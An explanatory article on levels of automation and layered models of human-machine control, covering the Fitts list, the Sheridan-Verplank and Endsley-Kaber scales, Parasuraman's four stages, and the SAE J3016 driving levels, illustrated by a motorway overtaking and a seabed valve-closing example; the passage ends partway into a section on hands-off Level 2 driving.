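# Levels of automation and layered models of human-machine cooperation in driving and robotics

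## Dividing control between a person and a machine

Levels of automation and layered models both describe how a person and a machine divide control of something, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. A level of automation is a step on an ordered scale of how much of a task or decision the machine handles without the person. A layered model splits the task into parts, from planning a route down to moment-to-moment steering, and shows what the person and the machine each do in every part. Both come from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Engineers use them to decide what a machine may do and what its user still has to do.

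### Basic terms

In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) say that an agent in a human-machine system has control if its influence moves the situation towards, or keeps it within, what the agent prefers. They give the example of two people carrying a small table, who both bear the weight and steer. If a plain wagon replaces one of them, the wagon helps with the load but controls nothing. If the wagon has sensors and motors and steers clear of obstacles, it shares control of the table with the person.

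A task is a piece of work with a goal, such as keeping a car in its lane or closing a valve. Doing a task usually means repeating a loop of perceiving the situation, deciding, acting, and perceiving the result. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, mark the points on this loop where the operator receives information, can decide, and can affect the process. An operator who has lost any one of these points may no longer be in control, even while sitting in the operator's seat.

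Definitions of automation differ in scope. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, describes automation as a device's "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human formerly carried out. *Automation*, a chapter in a textbook on human-computer interaction, quotes a wider definition, in which the device may perform the function "partially or fully" and the function need only be one that a person could conceivably do. Only the wider definition clearly covers a steering system that works while the driver's hands stay on the wheel.

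Authority is what an agent is permitted to control, which differs from what it is able to do and what it must answer for afterwards. A steering motor may be strong enough to turn a car's wheels sharply but be permitted to make only small corrections. Flemisch and colleagues treat authority as a precondition of control.

A mode is a state of the human-machine system in which controls and duties have a particular meaning. For example, pressing the accelerator means something different when cruise control is on, because the car returns to its set speed once the driver lets go.

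Workload is the share of a person's limited capacity for attention and action that a task uses. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A machine that takes over most of a job lowers the person's workload but can also reduce their situation awareness, since they may stop following events closely enough to step in.

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

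Function allocation is the design step in which engineers decide which jobs go to people and which to machines. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society describes the usual procedure as working backward from the output the system should deliver. The analyst derives the conditions for reaching that output, then predicts whether a person or automation would meet each subgoal more reliably and cheaply.

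The best-known attempt at a general rule for dividing work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In 1951 a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote a research plan for the US Air Navigation Development Board. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman et al., 1951) included eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better, which later writers call the Fitts list.

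| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
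| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurement. For example, the human eye can see a match flare fifteen miles away on a dark night, and even in ideal conditions a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. It also warned, correctly, that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do later. In 1951 the group reported no success in building a machine that reasons inductively, but machine learning now does this routinely by deriving general patterns from examples.

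Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better. The report containing the list is more careful, and outlines four possible air traffic systems: fully automatic control, automatic control with human monitoring, semi-automatic control with people doing certain critical functions, and control by people with machine help.

Fitts and colleagues' argument about monitoring has held up better than their list of what people and machines each do better. A person who must take over in an emergency needs to understand the traffic at that moment and just before it, so the monitor has to stay alert and informed constantly. But long spells with little to do make people bored and inattentive, which makes monitoring one of the worst jobs to give someone who has to stay alert. Fitts and colleagues concluded that machines should generally monitor people, though they listed the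 claim that people monitor poorly among the hypotheses that still needed testing.

### Why yes or no was too coarse

Assigning each function to either the person or the machine doesn't work for the many functions they need to share. Flemisch and colleagues describe an older distinction between assistance, where the machine supports the person, and automation, where it takes over the main task. They consider this distinction too black and white, since in many situations the person and the machine should act at the same time, or authority should pass between them as conditions change. According to HFES, even the functions that designers assign to people are usually performed best with machine help in sensing, processing and displaying information.

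One way to describe how a person and a machine divide control is a level scale, which measures how much the machine does. The ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 runs from the person deciding everything to the machine acting without involving the person.

Layered models describe which parts of a task the machine contributes to. For moving vehicles, Flemisch and colleagues separate navigation (the route), guidance (the next manoeuvre) and control in the narrow sense (stability and direction from moment to moment), and order them by urgency. These layers are more generally called strategic, tactical and operational. If two people are carrying a table and a third person watching them calls out "turn around", the third person acts on the tactical layer without touching the table.

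Knowing how much of the work a machine does is different from knowing which part of the task it does. A machine that does most of the work may be picking the route or steering, and a machine that works on the operational layer may or may not work alone. The two are easy to confuse because similar terms are used for both. *Toward AI standardization* (2025), a paper on collaboration between drivers and vehicles, describes "layered autonomy" as a control architecture with multiple levels, each with its own scope of authority. Those levels are parts of the task, not amounts of automation.

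### First example: a car overtakes a truck

Suppose a car is on a motorway with adaptive cruise control and lane centring switched on. Adaptive cruise control works the accelerator and brakes. It holds the speed the driver has set, and slows the car to keep a set gap behind a slower vehicle. Lane centring works the steering. It uses a camera to find the lane markings and a motor to turn the wheel, which keeps the car in the middle of the lane. The driver's hands rest on the wheel, so the driver can feel the motor's corrections and overrule them by pushing harder. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes this kind of arrangement as partial automation, which controls acceleration and steering together but needs continuous human supervision.

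Suppose the driver has set 120 km/h and a gap of two seconds. The car comes up behind a truck doing 90 km/h, slows to match it and follows 50 metres behind. Left alone, it would follow the truck indefinitely, because neither system in this car can start a lane change. The driver checks the mirrors, indicates and steers into the left lane. Lane centring pauses while the indicator is on and resumes between the new markings. With the road ahead clear, the cruise control accelerates back to 120 km/h. At a gentle 1 m/s², the car needs about 20 seconds and 600 metres to get from 50 metres behind the truck to 50 metres in front of it, and the driver then steers back into the original lane.

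| Decision | Time scale | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Which route to take, and whether the exit is too close to bother passing | Minutes to hours | Driver |
| What speed and gap to set | Minutes | Driver |
| Whether to pass the truck | Tens of seconds | Driver |
| When to pull out, and when to move back | A few seconds | Driver |
| How to steer across the line | About five seconds | Driver, while lane centring gives way |
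| Where to sit within the lane | Fractions of a second, without pause | Lane centring, with the driver's hands on the wheel |
| How hard to accelerate or brake | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Cruise control, unless the driver uses a pedal |
| Whether to step in when a system errs | One or two seconds | Driver |

During this manoeuvre, the driver and the car sometimes steer together and sometimes take turns, as when lane centring gives way to the driver and then resumes. *DEV* (2025), a framework for adapting driving automation to risk, calls the first shared control and the second traded control, and notes that a system can combine them. The paper says it is still an open question which combination of features should be on at a given moment to keep risk lowest.

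If, in the same example, the lane markings are worn away halfway past the truck, lane centring may switch off while cruise control stays on. The driver's hands have not moved, but the mode has changed and the driver alone is now steering. Fitts and colleagues cite flight tests that give a rough idea of how long a driver might take to respond. In these tests, blindfolded, disoriented pilots got their sight back and had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. A driver with both hands on the wheel may well be quicker, but at 120 km/h a car travels 50 metres in 1.5 seconds.

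### Second example: a valve on the seabed

An operator on a ship has to use an underwater vehicle's robotic arm to close a valve on the seabed, about 1,500 metres down. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) counts valve operation among the representative underwater tasks, and lists poor visibility, communication delay and controlling contact forces in moving water among the remaining difficulties. Many underwater vehicles have a cable that carries live video with little delay, but the one in this example has none, so commands and pictures travel through the water as sound.

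Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, from the late 1970s, calculates how long an operator's response is delayed. At about 5,000 feet, a signal takes one second each way. Sending a coarse picture of 80,000 bits at 10,000 bits a second takes another eight seconds. The operator therefore sees a scene at least nine seconds old, and any response reaches the vehicle a second later, at least ten seconds after the event. If the event happens just after a picture is taken, it doesn't appear until the next one, and the delay can reach 18 seconds. If the vehicle's arm turns a valve handle in five seconds, the movement is over before the first picture of it reaches the ship.

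Verplank simulated driving a vehicle under these conditions. With pictures alone, an operator could follow a ridge on the seabed only extremely slowly, and half the course took about five minutes. The whole course took three minutes when the display also showed a symbol for the vehicle's predicted position, which moved at once with the joystick. Sending a picture only when the operator asked for one encouraged people to move a little, stop and wait for confirmation. The simulation was preliminary and did not include currents or an arm, which would both make the real job harder.

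Delay also affects operators who work through satellites. *Advanced ROV Autonomy for Efficient Remote Control in the DexROV Project* (2016) describes a plan to run underwater vehicles from an office on shore, over a link with too much delay and too many dropouts for the operator to control the vehicle directly. After field trials, IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2018) reported that working from shore was feasible in principle, but that it was important for the system to detect what the operator intended and carry out tasks wholly or partly by itself. The article found "no black or white with respect to autonomy", only different levels that suit different link conditions.

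For the valve, the example follows a division of work that Brooks and Sheridan tested in a laboratory in the early 1980s and described in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. Their tests involved no time delay. The operator moved the robot's hand to the valve, lined it up with the axis of rotation and told the computer to open or close the valve. The computer then turned the handle and checked its resistance to tell whether the job was done. On the seabed, the vehicle must also hold itself still against the current.

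| Decision | Time scale | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Which valve to close, and whether to close it now | Minutes to hours | Operator, with colleagues on the ship |
| Where to station the vehicle | Minutes | Operator |
| How to bring the hand to the handle and line it up | Tens of seconds to minutes, in short moves with waits between | Operator |
| When to start turning | Seconds, plus the delay | Operator |
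| How far to turn, and when to stop | Seconds | Computer on the vehicle |
| How hard to press and twist | Fractions of a second | Computer on the vehicle |
| How to hold position against the current | Fractions of a second to seconds, without pause | Computer on the vehicle |
| Whether to call the job off | 10 to 18 seconds late, when the operator works from pictures | Operator |

The split could also be reversed. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment with a robot arm and a valve on an industrial panel. The operator names the target by typing "wheel valve". In one condition, the operator then raises two fingers and confirms with a closed fist, and the robot approaches and grasps the valve by itself. The operator makes the quarter turn under shared control. A person can do that when the arm responds at once, but over the acoustic link, the handle's resistance would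 take at least a second to register on the ship.

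## The ten-level scale and the four stages of information processing

The ten-level scale comes from research on jobs much like closing the valve on the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what engineers knew about controlling undersea vehicles remotely, focusing mainly on the vehicles' arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls remotely. The table of levels takes up three pages of the 188-page report, which came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report's other topics range from programming languages for robot arms to theories of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while the machine acts.

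### Why undersea work needed levels

The vehicle in the valve example has no cable. *Coping with delays*, an article on underwater robot arms, describes sound as the only suitable long-range channel for such a vehicle. With a two-second round trip for signals, a correction from the ship arrives half a cycle late if the swell rocks the vehicle back and forth every four seconds. The vehicle has already swung to the other side by then, so the correction pushes it further off position.

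Contact with the valve also happens too fast to control over the link. Suppose the robot's hand hits the handle at 2 cm a second, and the force then rises by 10 newtons for every further millimetre of travel. In two seconds the hand would travel 40 mm and the force would reach 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40 kg load. A computer on the vehicle that checks the force 100 times a second can stop the hand after 0.2 mm, at 2 newtons.

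A computer on the vehicle therefore has to run these fast loops, but slower decisions, such as which valve to close, can stay with the operator. Sheridan and Verplank admitted that nobody yet had robots able to do such work alone, or the understanding to build them (quoted in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*). Levels of automation were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, adds that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

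### The ten levels

The table below paraphrases the 1978 wording. The right-hand column shows what changes at each step.

| Level | What the person and the computer do | Change from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Who finds the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | Whether the computer recommends |
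| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | Who chooses |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Who acts |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | Approval becomes a veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The person loses the veto |
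| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | What the person learns |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know | What the person learns |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Who decides that there is a job |

For example, a robot might grip a valve handle from above or from the side. At level 2, the computer lists both grips and the operator picks one. At level 5, the computer proposes the side grip and waits for the operator to agree. At level 7, it grips the handle from the side and then reports what it did.

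Most later papers use a version of the scale from 2000, which has shorter wording and slightly different numbering. In that version, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them down to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. A computer that suggests one option is therefore at level 3 in the 1978 version and at level 4 in the 2000 version. The two versions largely agree from level 5 to level 9.

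According to Johnson and colleagues, the title of the original table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore means that the computer has full control of one small decision, not of a whole vehicle. Other researchers extended the scale to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected". He also wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank never intended to offer guidance for design.

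### What the scale mixes together

Johnson and colleagues trace the scale back to six functions that Sheridan and Verplank listed. Three are parts of the task itself: getting options, selecting an action and starting it. The other three are ways for the person and the computer to coordinate: requesting options, approving the action and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues object that using a single numbered scale means treating all six as amounts of the same thing.

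They also question whether the levels are in the right order. Whichever side filters the options may have more influence than the side that chooses among them, even though finding options seems like the lesser job. If five grips would work and the computer shows the operator only two, the operator makes the final choice, but the computer has already ruled out three that the operator never saw.

The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion because it can mean either how much a machine can do without help or how free it is from outside direction. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a computer that can find options, select one and carry it out, but does each step only when a person asks or approves. Calling this computer "semi-autonomous" because it falls near the middle of the scale would hide the fact that it needs no help with the task but is not free to act on its own initiative.

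The order is still reasonable for a single decision with a known set of options. From level 1 to level 7, the person gets fewer chances to change the outcome. Levels 8 and 9 then reduce what the person learns afterwards, which matters if another decision follows. The objection about filtering is harder to answer, since the scale has no separate level for options that the computer leaves out.

In *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020) accept that levels of automation describe a machine's authority to make individual decisions, but find that the levels give little insight into how the whole system operates. They classify systems by the commands a person has to give, from direct control to setting a mission.

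### Four stages instead of one decision

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They divided information processing into four stages and gave each its own level of automation. The examples here come from undersea work.

| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
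|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A camera turns to wherever the operator points it | The computer decides which readings to show and leaves out the rest |
| Analysing it | A display projects the vehicle's position a few seconds ahead | The computer combines several readings into one conclusion, such as "valve closed" |
| Selecting an action | The computer lists possible grips | The computer picks a grip without asking |
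| Carrying it out | A motor adds force to the operator's own movement | The computer turns the handle from start to finish |

Verplank's display predicted where the vehicle would be before the next picture arrived and showed this to the operator, who still chose every movement. This automated the analysis stage at a low level. Such an aid does not fit the 1978 scale well because the computer does not find or choose options.

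The levels of automation at different stages can vary almost independently. In a hospital, a computer might make a diagnosis by itself while a doctor chooses the treatment, or the doctor might make the diagnosis and enter it into a program that recommends a treatment. A few combinations make no sense, though. For example, if a computer has full authority to select an action and see it through without the person, the stage of carrying out the action has to be highly automated too.

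One reason to separate the stages is that a machine can be wrong in different ways at each. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, even if nobody knows which at the time. Whether a recommended treatment is right also depends on how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient compared with leaving a sick one untreated. A doctor and a computer can assign the same probabilities and still reach different recommendations about surgery because they weight those harms differently, and better sensors won't resolve that difference.

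The ten descriptions fit only the stage of selecting an action, since they are about options, approval and vetoes. For the other three stages, Parasuraman and colleagues described a range from low to high without defining ten separate levels. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as a distribution of control over the functions of information processing.

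### How to choose a level

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for designers:

1. List the functions of the system and sort them into the four stages.
2. Give each function a provisional level.
3. Ask how that level would affect the person. The main criteria are workload, situation awareness, loss of skill, and complacency, which means trusting the machine so much that one stops checking it. Change the level if the effects are bad.
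4. Ask how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost. Change the level again if necessary.
5. Repeat the checks until the levels no longer need changing.

For air traffic control, they favoured high automation in gathering and analysing information, as long as the automation is reliable. They favoured high automation in selecting and carrying out actions only where the risk is low. Where the risk is higher, they thought the computer should at most suggest an action to the controller.

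Risk here means the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Suppose a computer wrongly concludes that a valve is closed once in 200 operations, and each mistake costs $100,000. The expected loss is $500 per operation. If the ship costs $60,000 a day, a one-minute check by the operator costs about $42. The check pays for itself if it catches more than about 8% of the computer's mistakes. It would not pay if the computer were perfectly reliable, or if each mistake cost $1,000 and the operator caught every one.

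The calculation works because both sides are in dollars. The human criteria in step 3 are harder to combine, because the procedure doesn't specify how to weigh, for example, lower workload against poorer situation awareness. Designers can use it as a checklist, but two competent teams could follow every step and choose different levels. Sheridan came to doubt that anyone could do better. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and that large systems will mostly depend on experience, art and trial and error.

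Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues find that levels are valuable for engineers but that levels alone aren't clear enough for users. Users encounter modes and the changes between them. A system capable of higher levels can offer more modes, and the researchers warn that too many modes can confuse people dangerously.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Mica Endsley and David Kaber developed a different ten-level scale, mainly to keep people involved in the work. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine over the Pacific. The pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Kaber and Endsley blame such cases partly on designers who automate everything they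 can and leave the person to watch. They wanted designers to consider the abilities of both the person and the computer, in normal operation and after a failure.

Their scale assigns four functions to the person, the computer or both. Monitoring means scanning displays to see the system's state. Generating means coming up with options, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out.

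| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
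| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Shared control" and "supervisory control" have narrower meanings here than usual. Shared control would usually include action support. Supervisory control usually means that a person sets goals and steps in when needed, which could describe several of these levels.

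Endsley and Kaber's scale can describe joint physical work, which Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale cannot. A car with lane centring switched on and the driver's hands on the wheel fits action support, because the driver decides where to go and both the driver and the car steer. But Endsley and Kaber's scale does not cover what the computer tells the person. Levels 7, 8 and 9 of the 1978 scale, which differ only in when the computer reports, all become supervisory control if the person is still monitoring.

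It also divides the work differently from the four stages. Generating and selecting both belong to the action-selection stage, while analysing information has no column of its own. A computer that diagnoses a fault but suggests no remedy is therefore easier to place in Parasuraman and colleagues' model than in this one.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, present the scale as suitable for a wide range of physical and mental tasks, and report testing it in a simulator with thirty people. They had in mind aircraft, factories, air traffic systems and remote robots, where operators have several goals, many tasks compete for their attention, and there is little time.

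### Degree of automation

A system with a level at each of four stages has a profile of four numbers. Researchers who want to know whether people cope worse as automation increases need to say which of two profiles has more of it. They use an ordering called degree of automation, which rests on three postulates, all other things being equal:

- A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
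- The same level at a later stage is more automation.
- It follows that higher levels combined with automation at more stages is more automation.

The first postulate is close to a definition, but the second is a choice that someone could reasonably reject. The argument for it is that a machine that selects or carries out an action takes over more of the person's part in the outcome than one that only supplies information.

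If each stage has ten levels, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible profiles. Each profile lists the levels for gathering, analysing, selecting and carrying out, in that order. System A has the profile (6, 4, 2, 1) and system B has (6, 4, 5, 7). B matches A at the first two stages and is higher at the last two, so B has the higher degree of automation.

System C has levels (1, 8, 1, 1) and system D has levels (1, 1, 3, 1). C has a powerful diagnostic program and no other automation, while D has no diagnostic program but suggests actions. C's automation is at a higher level and D's is at a later stage, so the postulates don't rank one above the other.

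The levels add up to 11 for C and 6 for D, but these sums don't help because they treat every stage as equally important, which contradicts the second postulate. Designers could instead multiply each level by a weight for its stage. C leads by seven levels in analysis and D leads by two in selection, so D comes out ahead if selection counts more than 3.5 times as much as analysis. Nobody has a measurement that could settle whether it does. The levels are ranks, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8.

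Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Comparing levels stage by stage ranks only about 18% of the 49,995,000 pairs of different profiles. For a single stage, the second level is at least as high as the first in 55 of the 100 ordered pairs of levels. For four stages, that makes 55⁴ = 9,150,625 ordered pairs of profiles, or 9,140,625 without the 10,000 that pair a profile with itself. The second postulate ranks some more pairs, such as (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 1, 1), but it can't rank C and D. The ranked share may be much higher among actual products, because automation at a late stage usually comes with automation at the earlier ones.

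Endsley and Kaber's scale has the same problem if their four functions are treated as stages. Between batch processing and shared control, the computer gains a part in generating options but no longer implements them alone. Between blended decision making and the rigid system, it takes over generating options entirely but loses its part in selecting one. Each change raises the level number by one, but the postulates don't rank either pair of levels.

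### The valve, stage by stage

Closing the valve takes many decisions, such as when to start turning the handle and when to stop, so the levels have to apply to each one separately. The computer might send the operator a short report after it stops turning the handle.

| Stage | When to start turning | When to stop turning |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: the operator asks for pictures | High: sensors in the arm measure angle and resistance continuously |
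| Analysing it | Low: the operator judges whether the hand lines up with the handle | High: the computer takes a rise in resistance as a sign that the valve is closed |
| Selecting an action | Level 1: the operator gives the order | Level 7: the computer decides to stop and reports afterwards |
| Carrying it out | High: the computer drives the arm | High: the computer stops the arm |

The decision to stop has at least as much automation at every stage, so it has the higher degree of automation. The 1978 scale alone would show the gap between levels 1 and 7, but the stages also show that the weak point is the analysis. Resistance rises when a valve closes, but also when the valve jams or debris gets in the way. In either of the latter cases, the computer can measure the resistance perfectly and stop the arm correctly, and still report that a half-open valve is closed.

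One remedy is to split the decision again. The computer should stop pushing immediately, without approval, because a command from the ship would come too late. Before it reports success or tries again with more force, it can send the angle and resistance to the operator and wait for approval, which is level 5. If the operator takes five seconds to decide and messages take one second each way, the pause lasts seven seconds. This does little harm while the hand is holding a handle that isn't moving.

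The example also shows that the profile leaves out how long the operator has to object. Suppose the designers choose level 6 for trying again with more force, so that the computer announces its plan and goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the computer waits two seconds, but the announcement takes one second to reach the ship and an objection takes one second to come back, the operator has no time to think. The system is nominally at level 6, but the operator has no more power to stop it than at level 7. The original wording rules this out because it gives the operator "plenty of time", but a designer who records only the number 6 would miss that condition.

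Comparing whole systems is harder still. In the experiment with the industrial panel, the robot approached and grasped the valve by itself, and the operator helped turn it. On the seabed, the operator guides the hand to the handle and the computer turns it. Each system is more automated in a different part of the job, so stages and levels can describe each part, but they can't rank the two systems unless someone decides how much each part should count.

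## The SAE levels of driving automation

Carmakers and regulators usually describe a car by six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, rather than by the ten-level scale or the four stages. SAE International, a society of engineers, first published the six levels in 2014 in a document known as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

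J3016 defines terms for driving automation and sets no requirements for how well a car must drive. It classifies systems by what they do and what they leave to the person, so a system can qualify as Level 4 even if it drives badly.

### What counts as driving

The levels depend on the dynamic driving task, which SAE International defines as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts:

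- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, recognising objects and events, and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- signalling to other road users with lights, the horn or gestures

These parts belong to the operational and tactical layers. The definition excludes the strategic layer, so decisions about where to go, when and by what route do not affect the level. For example, a navigation system that picks the route does not raise a car's level, and a person still chooses the destination of a Level 5 car.

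The third and fourth parts together make up object and event detection and response. If a tyre comes off the truck ahead, this means noticing the tyre, recognising it as something to avoid, and braking or swerving.

The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. A person may take over and keep driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. Driving and performing the fallback are separate abilities. A system might drive well in a traffic jam but have no reliable way of reaching the shoulder after its radar fails.

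The operational design domain is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

### Five questions

SAE International bases the level on five facts about a system, which work as a sequence of questions:

1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis?
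2. Does it do both at the same time?
3. Does it also do all the detecting of objects and events, and all the responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary?
5. Can it do all this in any conditions that a typical driver could manage?

The level is the number of yes answers before the first no.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Conditions |
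|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
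| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The motorway car from the first example has adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which together control speed and steering, so the first two answers are yes. The third answer is no, because the driver has to watch for whatever these systems miss. The cruise control responds to the truck and lane centring responds to the markings, but neither may recognise a loose tyre. The car is therefore at Level 2.

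The car changes level as it overtakes the truck. Lane centring pauses while the indicator is on, leaving only cruise control working. In a proposal for UN rules on driver assistance, the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024) treats such a loss of automated steering or speed control as a temporary drop from Level 2 to Level 1. By that reading, the car drops to Level 1 as it pulls out, returns to Level 2 beside the truck, and repeats the sequence as it moves back. These changes make little difference to the most important part of the driver's job, which is to watch the road throughout.

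The table lists steering as the system's task at Level 2, but in this car the driver's hands are on the wheel, and the driver and the motor may both be turning it. J3016 has no separate class for steering shared by the driver and the system.

### Features in use

A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, and one vehicle may have features at several levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 system for highways, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 system that parks the car after everyone has got out. With all of them off, the car is at Level 0. "A Level 4 car" is therefore a misleading description of most cars with a Level 4 feature. The description fits a driverless taxi that people don't normally drive, because the vehicle and its feature have the same level.

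The word "sustained" in the first question excludes systems that intervene only for a moment. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car without any action by the driver, but the driver's job before and after is the same as in a car without it. Stability control and systems that nudge a car back into its lane fall outside the levels for the same reason. Old-fashioned cruise control is also excluded, because it holds a set speed but doesn't respond to other vehicles. A car with this kind of cruise control and lane centring would be at Level 1, even though the driver isn't touching the pedals and may not be touching the wheel.

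China's national standard, GB/T 40429, also has six levels numbered 0 to 5, but it differs from J3016 at the bottom. Its Level 0 covers emergency assistance, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings, whereas Level 0 in J3016 means that no driving automation is working. Conventional cruise control is outside the Chinese scale because it can't detect objects or events.

Leaving out momentary interventions makes J3016 simpler, but it also means that a car could closely follow Fitts and colleagues' advice that machines should monitor people and still be at Level 0. Such a car would watch everything around it, let the driver drive and step in only to prevent a crash. From Level 0 to Level 2, the driver does less of the steering and braking and more of the monitoring.

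### The maker decides

A feature's maker assigns its level according to how it intends people to use the feature. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", so no test can establish them. Failures on the road don't automatically change the level, and a Level 5 system that meets one road it can't handle is still Level 5. Similarly, a person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving still has the role of taking over when necessary, even though they can't perform it.

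A prototype's level also depends on whether the finished product is meant to need supervision. A company testing a Level 4 system may have a trained driver supervise it from behind the wheel, and the system remains Level 4 because the company doesn't intend the finished product to need supervision. If another company sold a system that drove identically but told its customers to watch the road, that system would be Level 2. An outside observer therefore couldn't determine either system's level from how the car drives.

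The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level according to how the feature is designed to be used rather than how well it performs. A level based on performance could change after a software update or in a snowstorm, and the person in the driver's seat needs to know their duties in advance. But the company that assigns the level also has the most to gain from it. In an interview that SAE International published after the 2021 revision, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, argued that a company selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability and that its competitors would probably expose it. These risks deter companies from claiming too high a level. They do less to deter a company from choosing Level 2 for a system that rarely needs help, which leaves the duty to supervise with the driver.

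### From the German categories to the 2021 edition

In 2012, a group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) sorted driving automation into five categories, from "driver only" to "fully automated", to study its legal consequences. According to SAE International, its task force largely adopted these categories for the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. The task force added Level 5, renamed some of the categories, and defined supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task.

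The extra level can confuse readers of older German work. BASt's "fully automated" category was for systems that could reach a safe state by themselves within a limited set of conditions, which is close to Level 4, whereas "full" automation in J3016 has no such limits. Likewise, BASt's "highly automated" is closer to Level 3 than to SAE International's "high automation".

The first edition used "driving mode" for the conditions in which a system works. SAE International later replaced the term with "operational design domain", because "driving mode" was imprecise and left out many of those conditions. Further editions followed in 2016, 2018 and 2021. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) already excluded momentary interventions. The main additions in 2021 concerned people who remotely assist or drive a vehicle.

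The 2021 edition is still current but is being revised. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists it as a standard to be revised. The entry of the same title from DIN, the German standards body, gives August 2023 as the start of work on the next version.

### Hands off at Level 2

Suppose the motorway car gets a better system. The driver can now let go of the wheel, and the car overtakes the truck by itself, including both lane changes. Most people would guess that the car's level has gone up, because it does far more than before.

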